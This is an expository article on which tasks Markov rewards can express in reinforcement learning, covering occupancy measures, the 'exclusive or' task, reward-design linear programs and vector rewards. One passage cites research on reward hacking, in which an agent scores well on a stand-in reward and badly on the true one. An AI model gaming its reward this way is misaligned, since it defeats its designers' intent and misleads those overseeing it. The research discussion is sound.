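# What Markov Rewards Cannot Express and What Reward Machines Add

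## Rewards, tasks and what it means for a reward to express a task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical signal, the reward. The designer specifies the whole task through the reward instead of telling the agent what to do at each step. In the standard theory the reward is *Markov*, meaning that it is a single number that depends only on the latest step and not on earlier ones.

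Since the late 2010s, theorists have studied which tasks Markov rewards can express, and they have found some ordinary tasks that no Markov reward can. Reward machines, small finite automata that let the reward depend on a bounded memory of the past, can express some of these tasks but not others. Making these results precise requires defining the environment, the task, and what it means for a reward to express a task, and researchers disagree about the last definition.

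### Environments, policies and returns

An *environment*, also called a controlled Markov process, consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a start state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. It does not include a reward, so we can compare different ways of stating an objective in the same environment. Adding a reward and a discount factor makes it a Markov decision process (MDP).

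The running example is a cleaning robot that alternates between an office and a kitchen, starting in the office. At each step it either sweeps or mops, then moves to the other room whichever it chose. The environment therefore has two states and two actions.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. A *stationary* policy depends only on the current state, though it may choose among actions at random. A stationary policy is *deterministic* if it fixes one action for each state, so the robot has four of these: sweep in both rooms, mop in both, and the two that sweep in one room and mop in the other. A *history-dependent* policy can depend on everything that has happened so far. For example, it might mop the kitchen only on every third visit. Most of the theory considers only stationary policies. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani,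 Williams and colleagues, 2023) justifies this restriction by pointing out that common algorithms such as Q-learning produce only stationary policies.

A *Markov reward* is a function R(s, a, s′) that assigns a number to each transition: the state, the action and the next state. The *return* of a run is the discounted sum of the rewards along it,

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

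where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Discounting makes early rewards count for more than late ones, and it keeps the infinite sum finite. The *value* of a policy, written J(π), is its expected return from the start. Suppose that γ = 0.5 and that sweeping pays 3 in either room while mopping pays nothing. If the robot sweeps the office and mops the kitchen, it receives 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, and its return is 3 + 0 + 0.75 + 0 + 0.1875 + … = 4. (Discount factors in practice are usually 0.9 or more; 0.5 keeps the arithmetic short.)

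A *history-based reward* may depend on the entire run so far. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) gives an example in which an agent in a simulated office receives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for completing three sub-tasks, but only if it completes them in the prescribed order. For the cleaning robot, a history-based reward might give 3 for sweeping the kitchen only when the robot has just mopped the office. No Markov reward can do this, because the transition (in the kitchen, sweep, arrive in the office) is the same whether or not the robot has just mopped the office.

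History-based rewards are in one sense too powerful to be interesting, because they can express any utility over finite histories. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a construction. Given any function u that assigns a utility to every finite history, the agent's reward at each step is the resulting change in u. Without discounting, these rewards sum to the utility of the whole history, up to a constant. But computing them requires, in general, a complete memory of the past. Even the cleaning robot has 2ⁿ possible histories after n steps, which is more than a million after twenty, whereas a Markov reward for it consists of four numbers.

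*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives this as one of the reasons for concentrating on Markov rewards. The paper adds that Markov rewards are standard in the field, and that economics, biology and psychology also tend to treat reward as the immediate worth of a state of affairs, such as the cost of a solar panel. Another reason is that Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, the step-by-step method of computing values that many planning and learning algorithms use.

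### Occupancy measures

Most of the impossibility proofs in this area rest on a single fact about Markov rewards, and stating it requires one more definition. The *occupancy measure* of a policy lists, for each transition, the expected discounted number of times that the policy makes it:

ρ(s, a, s′) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(the transition at step t is s, a, s′).

A transition that is certain to occur at the first step contributes 1, the same transition at the second step contributes γ, and so on. The entries sum to 1/(1 − γ). The cleaning robot is in the office at steps 0, 2, 4, …, so with γ = 0.5 the office gets a weight of 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 and the kitchen gets the remaining 2/3. Because the transitions are deterministic, four entries describe each policy completely.

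| Policy (office, kitchen) | Sweep office | Mop office | Sweep kitchen | Mop kitchen | Value if sweeping pays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sweep, sweep | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 6 |
| sweep, mop | 4/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 4 |
| mop, sweep | 0 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2 |
| mop, mop | 0 | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |

The fact in question is that **the value of a policy under a Markov reward is a linear function of its occupancy measure**:

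J(π) = Σ R(s, a, s′) · ρ(s, a, s′), with the sum running over all transitions.

The value is the expectation of a discounted sum of rewards, which equals the sum of the expectations of the discounted rewards. Because the reward is Markov, all the terms for the same transition contain the same number R(s, a, s′), and factoring it out leaves exactly ρ(s, a, s′). This factoring fails with a history-based reward, since the same transition may have different rewards on different occasions.

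Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, describe the result as a decomposition into two stages. First, the environment and the discount factor map each policy to a point, its occupancy measure. The reward then applies a linear function to that point. The designer controls only the second stage. The first can be arbitrarily complicated (occupancy is generally not linear in the policy's action probabilities), but it does not depend on the reward.

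Two consequences follow immediately. If two policies have the same occupancy measure, for example because they differ only in a state that neither of them ever reaches, then every Markov reward gives them the same value. And any linear relation that holds among occupancy measures also holds among values. In the table, the first and fourth rows add up to the same thing as the second and third, entry by entry. Hence, writing the office action first,

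J(sweep, sweep) + J(mop, mop) = J(sweep, mop) + J(mop, sweep)

under *every* Markov reward. With the rewards above this reads 6 + 0 = 4 + 2. Other rewards change the four values but cannot break the equation.

### The reward hypothesis, and Alice and Bob

The standard statement of the idea that rewards can express every task is the *reward hypothesis*, which Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004. It holds that we can adequately describe any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives step by step. Michael Littman restated the hypothesis in 2017. Bowling and colleagues observe that anyone who accepts both the hypothesis and John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals must conclude that solving reinforcement learning is sufficient for building AI.

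As it stands, the hypothesis is too informal to prove or refute, because it leaves undefined both what a goal is and what it takes for a reward to capture one. Abel and colleagues separate these two gaps with a thought experiment. Alice, a designer, has a task in mind, and Bob, a learning agent, will maximise whatever reward she gives him. Alice must work out what the task is and which reward will convey it to Bob. In their view, choosing a reward answers only the second question. They treat reward as a language for conveying tasks, so the tasks must be defined independently of reward before one can ask which of them a reward can express.

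Alice may not think of the task in numbers. She might think of it as an instruction in English ("balance this pole") or as the set of all winning positions on a chess board, two examples from a plain-language post by Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) that has the same title as the paper. She may also know much more about the environment than Bob can perceive.

Abel and Ho (2026) later made the comparison with language more explicit in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, which treats reward as syntax and preferences over policies as semantics. On this account, a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and what rewards convey is a ranking of policies. Multiplying every reward of the cleaning robot by ten, or adding 1 to the reward at every step, changes the policies' values but not their ranking.

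### Three kinds of task

Reinforcement learning researchers often treat a task as a goal to reach or an optimal policy. Abel and colleagues consider this too limited. Their example is a textbook grid of four cells by three, with a goal cell and a fire cell. If the task is only to reach the goal as quickly as possible, it doesn't distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that stays at the start forever. Neither is optimal, but Alice presumably cares which one she gets. Abel and colleagues therefore propose three richer definitions of a task.

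The first kind of task is a *set of acceptable policies*, which can be any non-empty set of deterministic stationary policies. For example, "always move in the same direction" on a grid has four acceptable policies, one for each direction. A single optimal policy is the special case where the set has one member.

A *partial ordering of policies* lets Alice say more. She might mark some policies as great, others as good and a few as disastrous, and leave the rest uncompared. A reward expresses the ordering if the policies' values, computed from the start state, satisfy every "greater than" and "equal to" relation in it.

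The third kind, a *partial ordering of trajectories*, ranks individual runs of some fixed length N. A reward expresses the ordering if the discounted N-step returns agree with it. These returns are not expectations, because the ordering compares runs rather than policies. This kind suits tasks in which it matters how the agent succeeds. For example, Alice may want the agent to reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or else to reach a subgoal within twenty.

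In these definitions, Abel and colleagues assume a finite environment, treat the discount factor as part of that environment, and judge policies only by their value at the start state. The last restriction is milder than it looks, because one can always add an artificial start state from which the agent moves at random to the states where evaluation should begin. In practice, rewards are also used to speed up learning by giving the agent intermediate feedback. Abel and colleagues set this use aside, so a reward that expresses a task perfectly may still be very hard to learn from.

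A reward can express a set of acceptable policies in two senses, and the choice between them affects the results. On the *strict* reading, all acceptable policies are optimal, and therefore equal in value, and every other policy is worse. On the *lenient* reading, acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each is better than every unacceptable one. Any set expressible on the strict reading is also expressible on the lenient one, but some sets are expressible only on the lenient reading.

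For example, suppose that Alice wants the cleaning robot to sweep at least one of the rooms and does not mind which. Three policies are acceptable, and the fourth, mopping in both rooms, is not. The reward that gives 3 for sweeping assigns the acceptable policies the values 6, 4 and 2 and the unacceptable one 0, so it expresses the task leniently. No Markov reward expresses the task strictly. If the three acceptable policies share a value v, the equation from the table becomes v + J(mop, mop) = v + v, so mopping in both rooms is also worth v. Abel and colleagues use an example of the same form to prove that the two readings differ. They also tested randomly chosen sets of policies in small environments and found many that a reward could express only leniently.

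The lenient reading seems closer to the ordinary sense of "acceptable", but an agent that maximises the reward above will end up sweeping both rooms, so the reward conveys a preference that Alice never had. The 2021 paper treats the strict reading as canonical because, under it, a set of acceptable policies is a special case of a policy ordering, with just two tiers. Five years later, Abel and Ho explain the same notion with the lenient condition. Claims about what rewards can do with "acceptable policies" may therefore rely on different definitions.

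### How much a reward has to get right

A Markov reward can always express a task if the task is a single deterministic stationary policy and expressing it only means making that policy optimal. Skalse and Abate construct such a reward by giving 0 when the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 when it takes any other. The prescribed policy then has value 0, the highest possible, and any policy that takes a different action in a state it reaches has a lower value. Skalse and Abate call the question of what rewards can express "rather trivial" under this definition.

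Markov rewards run into limits when Alice also cares how the suboptimal policies are ranked. Say she wants the robot to mop the office and sweep the kitchen. The recipe just given gives that policy a value of 0, mopping both rooms −2/3, sweeping both −4/3, and sweeping the office and mopping the kitchen −2. But suppose Alice mainly wants both jobs done, one in each room, and so considers this last policy the second best. No Markov reward can express that ranking. By the equation from the table, if (mop, sweep) is strictly better than both uniform policies, (sweep, mop) must be strictly worse than both.

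Skalse and Abate argue that a reward should rank all policies correctly, because finding a globally optimal policy is typically infeasible in a complex environment, such as a robotics problem. Training produces a suboptimal policy instead, so the reward has to rank correctly the policies that training might produce, and the only robust way to guarantee this is to rank every policy correctly. They therefore define a task as an ordering of all policies, including stochastic ones, and say that a reward expresses the task if its values reproduce that ordering. Subramani and colleagues adopt the same test because a full ordering contains strictly more information than a set of acceptable policies, which records no distinctions among acceptable policies or among unacceptable ones. This makes it the most sensitive to differences between formalisms of the measures they know. The test also continues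 a familiar question from decision theory, namely which preference orderings a utility function can represent.

There is a good case that requiring a full ordering of policies asks too much, because it includes pairs of very bad policies that no training process would ever have to choose between, and one misplaced pair counts as a failure to express the task. Work on reward hacking, in which an agent does well by a stand-in reward and badly by the true one, shows how demanding this requirement is. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses a weaker condition, that the two rewards must never rank a pair of policies in opposite ways, though one may rank two policies equally where the other does not. Over the set of all stationary policies, even this condition holds only if the two rewards induce the same ordering or one of them ranks all policies equally.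 The paper acknowledges that its definitions are conservative and suggests looking for approximate or probabilistic versions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the condition "particularly strict", and one of its results applies it to just two policies, the optimal policy under the learned reward and a reference policy.

Bowling and colleagues also object to defining a goal as an ordering of policies, because such an ordering already specifies how to behave and leaves the agent little to work out beyond executing the top-ranked policy. They prefer to define goals as preferences over histories, stated without reference to any environment, and to derive rankings of policies from these preferences once an environment is given. Subramani and colleagues leave open whether a reasonable person would hold the orderings that Markov rewards cannot express.

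Skalse and Abate's argument shows that the optimal policy alone is too weak a test for agents that seldom reach it. It does not quite show that every pair of policies matters, since the pairs that could plausibly come up in training may be a small fraction of the total. For reading the theorems, however, it is more useful to know which test implies which than to decide which is right. A reward that reproduces a full ordering of policies also meets any less detailed requirement that agrees with that ordering, so a positive result is strongest under the full test. Impossibility results are strongest under a lenient test, because if no Markov reward can separate even a few acceptable policies from the rest, the failure cannot be blamed on an overly detailed test.

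## Sets of acceptable behaviour that no Markov reward can pick out

Abel and colleagues consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies and an ordering of trajectories. They prove that, for each kind, there are environments in which no Markov reward expresses some task of that kind. They prove this with examples that need only two states and two actions. Some tasks are inexpressible because they distinguish between policies that always behave the same way. In others, a linear relation ties the values of several policies together, so no reward can raise the values of the acceptable policies without also raising the value of an unacceptable one.

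### Policies that differ only where the agent never goes

Suppose the agent starts in the left of two states and never reaches the right one as long as it takes action 2. Alice accepts only the policy that takes action 2 on the left and action 1 on the right. This policy and the one that takes action 2 in both states have the same value under every Markov reward, because they differ only in a state that neither reaches. No Markov reward can therefore express Alice's set of one policy. The earlier recipe can still make any single deterministic policy optimal, because it allows ties with policies that differ only in unreached states, whereas Alice's task does not.

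This is hard to count against Markov rewards in particular, because the two policies produce the same histories and so a history-based reward could not separate them either. Bowling and colleagues call this the "steady state" case. In their framework, the two policies must be equally good because they lead to the same distribution of outcomes. Abel and colleagues themselves point out that an axiom in earlier work by Silviu Pitis excludes such preferences. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) sets the case aside with a consistency condition, which requires that no acceptable policy have the same occupancy measure as an unacceptable one.

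### The "exclusive or" task

The second example meets Miura's condition, but no Markov reward can express it. It uses the cleaning robot's environment, in which either action leads to the other state. The states are now called A and B, and the actions 1 and 2. The agent starts in A or B with equal probability, and the discount factor is 0.9. Alice wants the agent to take different actions in the two states and does not mind which action goes with which state. The example is named after the "exclusive or" in logic, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

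Write (i, j) for the policy that takes action i in A and action j in B. The acceptable policies are (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the unacceptable ones are (1, 1) and (2, 2). By the same calculation as for the robot, the starting state gets a discounted weight of 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, and the other state gets about 4.74. Averaged over the two possible starts, each state gets 5, so

J(i, j) = 5 (R(A, i) + R(B, j)).

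The two acceptable policies between them use each action once in each state. So do the two unacceptable ones. Therefore

J(1, 2) + J(2, 1) = 5 (R(A, 1) + R(A, 2) + R(B, 1) + R(B, 2)) = J(1, 1) + J(2, 2).

Suppose both acceptable policies are optimal, with value v. Then the two unacceptable policies have values that add up to 2v, and neither can exceed v, so both equal v. Any Markov reward that makes the two acceptable policies optimal therefore makes all four policies optimal.

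The lenient reading does not help, because it requires the left-hand sum to be larger than the right-hand sum, and the two are equal. Replacing the random start with a fixed one changes the weights from 5 and 5 to 5.26 and 4.74, but the same terms still cancel.

The same example covers the other two kinds of task. A set of acceptable policies, on the strict reading, is already an ordering with two tiers. The problem also arises for trajectories if Alice compares two-step runs that start in A and prefers those in which the two actions differ. The return of such a run is R(A, i) + 0.9 R(B, j), and the returns of the two preferred runs again add up to the same total as those of the other two. Since each return belongs to one definite run, averaging over random outcomes does not cause the difficulty.

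Alice's requirement concerns a pair of choices, but a Markov reward scores each choice separately, so the reward for action 2 in B cannot depend on what the agent did in A. A history-based reward that gives 1 whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one would express the task. A small reward machine can compute that reward because it only has to store one action.

### Menus of permitted actions

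On the strict reading, Skalse and Abate characterise exactly which sets of policies a Markov reward can pick out. Suppose each state has a menu, a non-empty set of permitted actions. A set of policies is the set of optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if, for some choice of menus, it contains exactly the policies that always choose from the menu. One direction of the proof extends the recipe for a single policy by giving a reward of 0 to actions on the menu and −1 to all others. The other direction uses the fact that all optimal policies share the same optimal action values, which measure how much reward the agent can expect from taking each action in each state and acting optimally afterwards. The menu for a state consists of the actions with the highest value. The condition is exact when every state counts, for example because the agent may start anywhere. Otherwise it may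 not be exact, because policies can differ only in states the agent never reaches.

A menu description of the "exclusive or" task would have to list both actions in A and both in B, since one acceptable policy takes action 1 in A and action 2 in B, and the other does the reverse. But these menus also permit (1, 1) and (2, 2), which are unacceptable.

In this environment, the four policies form 15 non-empty sets. Each state has three possible menus, which makes nine combinations, so six of the 15 sets are inexpressible on the strict reading. Four of the six have three members, and all four are expressible on the lenient reading, as was the task of the robot that had to sweep at least one room. The other two are the "exclusive or" task and its mirror image, "take the same action in both states".

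Abel and colleagues introduce their theorem with a grid task, "always move in the same direction". In a smaller version with a grid of three cells by three, where the state is the agent's position, there are 4⁹ = 262,144 deterministic policies, of which four are acceptable. If the agent may start in any cell and all four acceptable policies are optimal, then every direction is optimal in every cell. All 262,144 policies are therefore optimal, including those that wander or move back and forth. Skalse and Abate use the same task as an illustration. They add that no Markov reward makes a randomised policy the only optimal one, so none can express "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability". If mixing the three moves is optimal, each move is optimal, and so is always playing rock.

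Abel and colleagues ask whether it would help Alice to choose the discount factor or the transition probabilities as well as the reward. They find that no choice makes the "exclusive or" task expressible, and the two causes together explain why. If the agent visits both states under both acceptable policies, the menu argument applies whatever the discount and the transitions are. If the new transitions keep the agent out of one state under some acceptable policy, changing that policy's action in that state produces an unacceptable policy with the same value.

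### Finding a reward, or showing that there is none

Many tasks do have a suitable Markov reward, and Abel and colleagues give a procedure that finds one or shows that none exists. The procedure solves a linear program, a problem of maximising a linear quantity subject to linear constraints, which standard methods do efficiently. Finding a reward can be written in this form because the value of each policy is linear in the unknown rewards.

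For a set of acceptable policies on the strict reading, the procedure works as follows.

1. Compute the occupancy measure of every acceptable policy.
2. List the "fringe", which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state, and compute their occupancy measures too.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value.
4. Require every policy on the fringe to be worse than the acceptable ones by at least a margin ε.
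5. Choose the rewards that make ε as large as possible. (They must stay within some fixed range, since otherwise multiplying them all by a constant would enlarge ε without limit.)

If the largest possible ε is positive, the rewards express the task; otherwise, no Markov reward does. In the "exclusive or" task, the fringe consists of the two unacceptable policies. Adding their constraints gives J(1, 1) + J(2, 2) + 2ε ≤ 2 J(1, 2). The right-hand side equals J(1, 2) + J(2, 1), which equals J(1, 1) + J(2, 2), so ε cannot be positive.

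Without the fringe, the program would be far too large. An environment with ten states and four actions has over a million deterministic policies, and comparing the acceptable ones with all the rest would take about as many constraints. But each policy has only 30 neighbours, because a neighbour differs in just one of the ten states, where it takes one of the three other actions.

If every acceptable policy beats every fringe policy, then it also beats every other unacceptable policy. This follows from the policy improvement theorem, which implies that one can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing the action in one state at a time, without the value ever falling. If the optimal policy were unacceptable, a sequence of such changes would lead to it from an acceptable policy and pass through a fringe policy on the way. That fringe policy would be at least as good as the acceptable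 policy where the sequence began, which contradicts the assumption. So the optimal policy is acceptable. This means that a sequence of improvements starting from any unacceptable policy must eventually enter the acceptable set. Just before it does, it reaches a fringe policy that is at least as good as the starting policy. Every acceptable policy is better than that fringe policy, and so better than the unacceptable one.

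The same reasoning gives a test that requires no computation. If a Markov reward expresses a set of acceptable policies, even leniently, then any member can be turned into any other by changing one action at a time without leaving the set. The policies (1, 2) and (2, 1) fail this test because every route between them passes through an unacceptable policy. So does any set of just two policies that differ in two or more states.

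In 2021 Abel and colleagues claimed only that some environments have tasks no Markov reward can express, though they thought examples likely for any number of states and actions greater than one. Abel and Ho now give an informal version in which *every* finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses. Taken literally, this is slightly too strong, because in an environment with one state, a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the others expresses any set. The stronger version is correct for environments with at least two states and at least two actions in each, because there is always a pair of policies that differ in two states.

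For an ordering of policies, the linear program has one constraint for each comparison that Alice makes. The program for an ordering of trajectories is simpler, because the discounted count of each transition can be computed directly from the trajectory. In all three cases the running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. That input includes Alice's description of the task. A full ordering of deterministic policies has one entry for each policy, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so the procedure is efficient only relative to the size of a description that may be enormous. Alice must also know the transition probabilities exactly.

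Abel, Dabney, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, suggest using a failed search to detect that the agent's description of the state is too poor for the task. In the "exclusive or" task, for example, if the state also recorded the agent's previous action, the agent could receive a Markov reward for choosing a different one.

### Restricted rewards and several environments

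The rewards in the linear program can be any real numbers. If Alice may use only finitely many values, the problem becomes NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Abel and colleagues prove this for orderings of policies and rewards of 0 or 1 by translating 3-SAT into a reward-design problem. 3-SAT asks for an assignment of true or false to variables that satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause contains three variables or negated variables and is satisfied if at least one of them is true.

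In the translation, the agent makes one choice, and each action leads at random to one of several final states, so an action's value depends on the average reward of those states. Each variable has two final states, one for "true" and one for "false". An action that leads to either with equal probability must be better than a certain reward of 0 and worse than a certain reward of 1, so exactly one of the two states has a reward of 1. Another action leads to the three states that would satisfy a given clause. It must also be better than a certain reward of 0, so at least one of the three has a reward of 1. A reward that satisfies all the comparisons therefore gives a solution to the puzzle. The encoding fails if rewards can be any real number, because every one of these states could have a reward of 0.5.

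Alice may also want one reward that works in several environments with the same states and actions. The procedure extends easily to this case by combining the constraints from all the environments in a single linear program. But this program may have no solution even when the task is expressible in each environment separately. In an example from Abel and colleagues, the agent moves from the start to state X or state Y with equal probability. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the second, these effects are swapped. The acceptable policies take action 1 in X and action 2 in Y. In the first environment this brings the agent to X and keeps it there, so the reward must be higher in X than in Y. The same policies bring the agent to Y and keep it there in the second environment, which requires a higher reward in Y.

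Abel and colleagues conclude that Alice must know exactly which environment Bob will inhabit. Their example supports this only for rewards that depend on the state alone. If rewards can also depend on the action, a reward of 1 for action 1 in X and for action 2 in Y, and 0 otherwise, expresses the task in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for these richer rewards, but they do not prove it.

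### Learning from a designed reward

In one small experiment, Abel and colleagues test how well an agent learns from a reward their procedure produced. The environment is the four-by-three textbook grid with the goal, the fire and one wall, and the agent starts in the bottom left corner. With probability 0.35, the agent slips and moves at a right angle to its chosen direction, with either side equally likely.

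The acceptable set contains two very cautious policies. Under both, when the agent is next to the fire, it moves at a right angle to the direction it needs to go until a slip carries it forward. Abel and colleagues used their procedure to design a reward for this set and compared it with the usual reward of +1 for entering the goal and −1 for entering the fire. They trained an agent with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error. Training lasted 250 episodes of ten steps, and the agent chose a random action a fifth of the time. They repeated this 50 times for each reward. After each episode, they took the policy the agent currently rated best and measured how closely it matched the nearer of the two acceptable policies, counting only the states it would reach.

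The agent quickly learned an acceptable policy with the designed reward, but with the usual reward it levelled off slightly below a perfect match. Abel and colleagues note that this does not show the usual reward is worse, because the two rewards convey different objectives and the agent was measured by how closely it matched the policies that the designed reward was built for. The designed reward also had an advantage that would be rare in practice, because someone had to write down the acceptable policies before constructing it. The experiment does show that a reward from the linear program can be easy to learn from, at least in an environment with a dozen cells.

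### Are the inexpressible tasks contrived?

In a second experiment, Abel and colleagues estimated how often a randomly chosen set of acceptable policies is expressible, which helps show whether failures like the two-state "exclusive or" occur only in contrived examples. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets and ran the procedure on each, under both the strict and the lenient reading. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and randomly drawn transition probabilities, and each set had two members. They varied six features one at a time: the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the size of the set and its "spread", or how much the acceptable policies differ from one another.

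The expressible fraction was below one in nearly all cases. It fell as the sets grew larger and, most sharply, as they became more spread out. Abel and colleagues infer that inexpressible tasks also arise outside contrived cases, but caution that the trends are probably specific to the environments they used.

The menu condition explains both trends. With four states and three actions, there are 81 deterministic policies and 3,240 pairs of them. A pair comes from a menu only if the two policies choose different actions in exactly one state, which is true of 324 pairs, or one in ten. For sets of three, the proportion is 108 in 85,320, or about one in 800. The more widely a set is spread, the less likely its policies are to differ in only one state.

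These proportions are weak evidence about the tasks that people actually want done, however, because they describe randomly chosen sets of policies. Real tasks have structure, which could make them more or less expressible than random sets. A natural example is better evidence, and Abel and colleagues give one in their post about the paper, in which an agent must go all the way round a grid with an obstacle in the middle, either clockwise or counterclockwise. The two acceptable policies are easy to describe. But if both are optimal, then both directions are optimal in every cell, so an agent that moves back and forth between two neighbouring cells forever does just as well. Whether a clockwise move is good depends on which way the agent was already going, which can't be determined from its position alone.

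In the natural examples, Alice is indifferent between several conventions but wants the agent to pick one and keep to it. She could therefore pick one for the agent, which is a more serious objection than that the examples are contrived. A reward for going clockwise is easy to write, and an agent that maximises it does something acceptable, so if Alice really is indifferent, she seems to lose nothing.

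That reply works well if the agent can find an optimal policy and Alice knows enough to pick a convention that suits it. In the "exclusive or" task, she could give a reward of 1 for action 1 in A and 1 for action 2 in B. The policy (1, 2) then has value 10, the two unacceptable policies have value 5, and (2, 1), which is as acceptable as (1, 2), has value 0. Until the agent finds (1, 2), it gets more reward for violating the task than for fulfilling it with (2, 1). If training stops before then, the agent may end up with an unacceptable policy when an acceptable one was available. Alice may also choose to reward clockwise movement when counterclockwise is much easier to learn, and the reward then steers the agent away from the easier option.

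### Vector rewards and the geometry of acceptable sets

In 2021 Abel and colleagues hoped for a precise characterisation of all the tasks that Markov rewards cannot express. For sets of acceptable policies, the menu condition provides one under the strict reading, and Miura provides one under the lenient reading. Miura's characterisation covers any finite collection of acceptable and unacceptable policies, including randomised ones, and allows some policies to belong to neither group.

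We can treat each policy's occupancy measure as a point in space. A Markov reward and a threshold divide this space with a flat boundary. Policies on one side have at least the threshold value, and those on the other have less. A flat boundary can separate the acceptable points from the unacceptable ones exactly when their convex hulls do not meet. The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages; for three points in a plane it is a triangle. In the "exclusive or" task, each point lists the discounted number of times the agent takes action 1 in A, action 2 in A, action 1 in B and action 2 in B. The acceptable policies are (5, 0, 0, 5) and (0, 5, 5, 0), and the unacceptable ones are (5, 0, 5, 0) and (0, 5, 0, 5). Both pairs have the midpoint (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5), so their hulls meet and no Markov reward can separate them.

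Miura notes that such tasks can be seen as violating the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which requires preferences between options to carry over to mixtures of them. If Alice prefers each acceptable policy to each unacceptable one, she should also prefer a coin toss between the two acceptable policies to a coin toss between the two unacceptable ones. But the two coin tosses have the same occupancy measure. Whether this makes Alice irrational depends on what she counts as an outcome. If outcomes are single transitions, weighted by how often they occur, the coin tosses are the same gamble and her preference is inconsistent. If outcomes are whole runs, the gambles are different, because the actions in a run always differ under the first and never under the second. In that case there is nothing wrong with her preference, and the problem is that runs are scored one transition at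 a time.

Miura mainly studies vector rewards, which have several numbers at each step. A policy counts as acceptable when its expected total in every dimension reaches a given minimum. Two dimensions are enough for the "exclusive or" task. Action 1 always gives a reward of (0, 0) and action 2 always gives (1, −1), while the minimum totals are 2 and −8. In the environment above, the totals are as follows.

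| Policy (A, B) | First total (at least 2) | Second total (at least −8) | Meets both minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | no |
| (1, 2) | 5 | −5 | yes |
| (2, 1) | 5 | −5 | yes |
| (2, 2) | 10 | −10 | no |

The first dimension counts how often the agent takes action 2, and the second is the negative of that count, so the two minimums require the count to lie between 2 and 8. A single number that the agent maximises cannot pick out this middle range.

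More generally, Miura proves that some vector reward separates the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones if and only if no unacceptable point lies in the convex hull of the acceptable points. This is much weaker than the requirement for a single reward, which is that the two hulls must not meet. Every consistent task that concerns only deterministic policies has a suitable vector reward, because the occupancy measures of these policies are corner points of the set of all possible ones, and a corner is never an average of other points. The reward needs at most one dimension per unacceptable policy, since a separate boundary can cut off each one, but that number can be very large. Abel and Ho accordingly list constrained objectives, which use minimums of this kind, among the goal languages that are more expressive than Markov rewards.

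The restriction to deterministic policies matters because an agent that only has to meet minimums may well randomise. A policy that tosses a coin at every step has the occupancy measure (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5). This is the midpoint of the two acceptable points, so by Miura's condition every vector reward that admits (1, 2) and (2, 1) also admits the coin-tossing policy. Yet this agent repeats its previous action half the time, which is what Alice wanted to prevent. Subramani and colleagues show that vector rewards can express every ordering of occupancy measures if Alice may rank the vectors of totals in any order she likes, instead of setting a minimum for each dimension. She could then exclude the coin-tossing policy by placing the midpoint below the two acceptable points. Their construction may need a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, which is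 eight even in this example, and they doubt that anyone can optimise such objectives in general.

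## Priorities, constraints, risk aversion and abilities as objectives

A vector reward keeps several totals separate, but the designer still has to decide how those totals determine which policy is better. A company that commissions a delivery robot may want it to put safety strictly before speed, or to go as fast as it can while keeping expected harm below a limit. The company may also want the robot to avoid gambles, or never to enter a place it could not get back from. Skalse and Abate find that a single Markov reward can almost never express objectives of these kinds, if expressing an objective means ranking all policies correctly. This failure matters much more for some of the objectives than for others.

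### Combining several rewards

Suppose the designer has written k Markov rewards, which give a policy the values J₁, J₂, …, Jₖ. An objective is a rule that ranks policies by these k values. Skalse and Abate study four such rules.

| Objective | One policy ranks above another if | A Markov reward can still express it if |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | it has a higher value under the most important reward, or ties there and has a higher value under the next, and so on | the less important rewards never have to break a tie |
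| Best worst case | the lowest of its k values is higher | one reward always gives the lowest value, or all the rewards rank policies alike |
| Thresholds met | it reaches more of the k thresholds | each threshold is one that all policies reach or none do |
| One reward with a floor on another | it reaches the floor and the other does not; if both do, it has more of the main reward; if neither does, it comes closer to the floor | all policies reach the floor, or none do, or the two rewards rank policies alike |

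They prove that if a Markov reward expresses such a rule, then some fixed weighted sum, w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ, also expresses it. The converse holds because a weighted sum of Markov rewards is itself a Markov reward.

The proof relies on values being linear in the occupancy measure. Suppose a reward R expresses the rule. The rule depends only on the k values, so two policies that agree on all of them must also have the same value under R. A linear function that is constant wherever k other linear functions are all constant must be a weighted sum of them, plus a constant. This holds here even though not every point in space is the occupancy measure of some policy, because the occupancy measures form a solid region within the space they span, and a linear function's values on a small part of that region determine it everywhere else.

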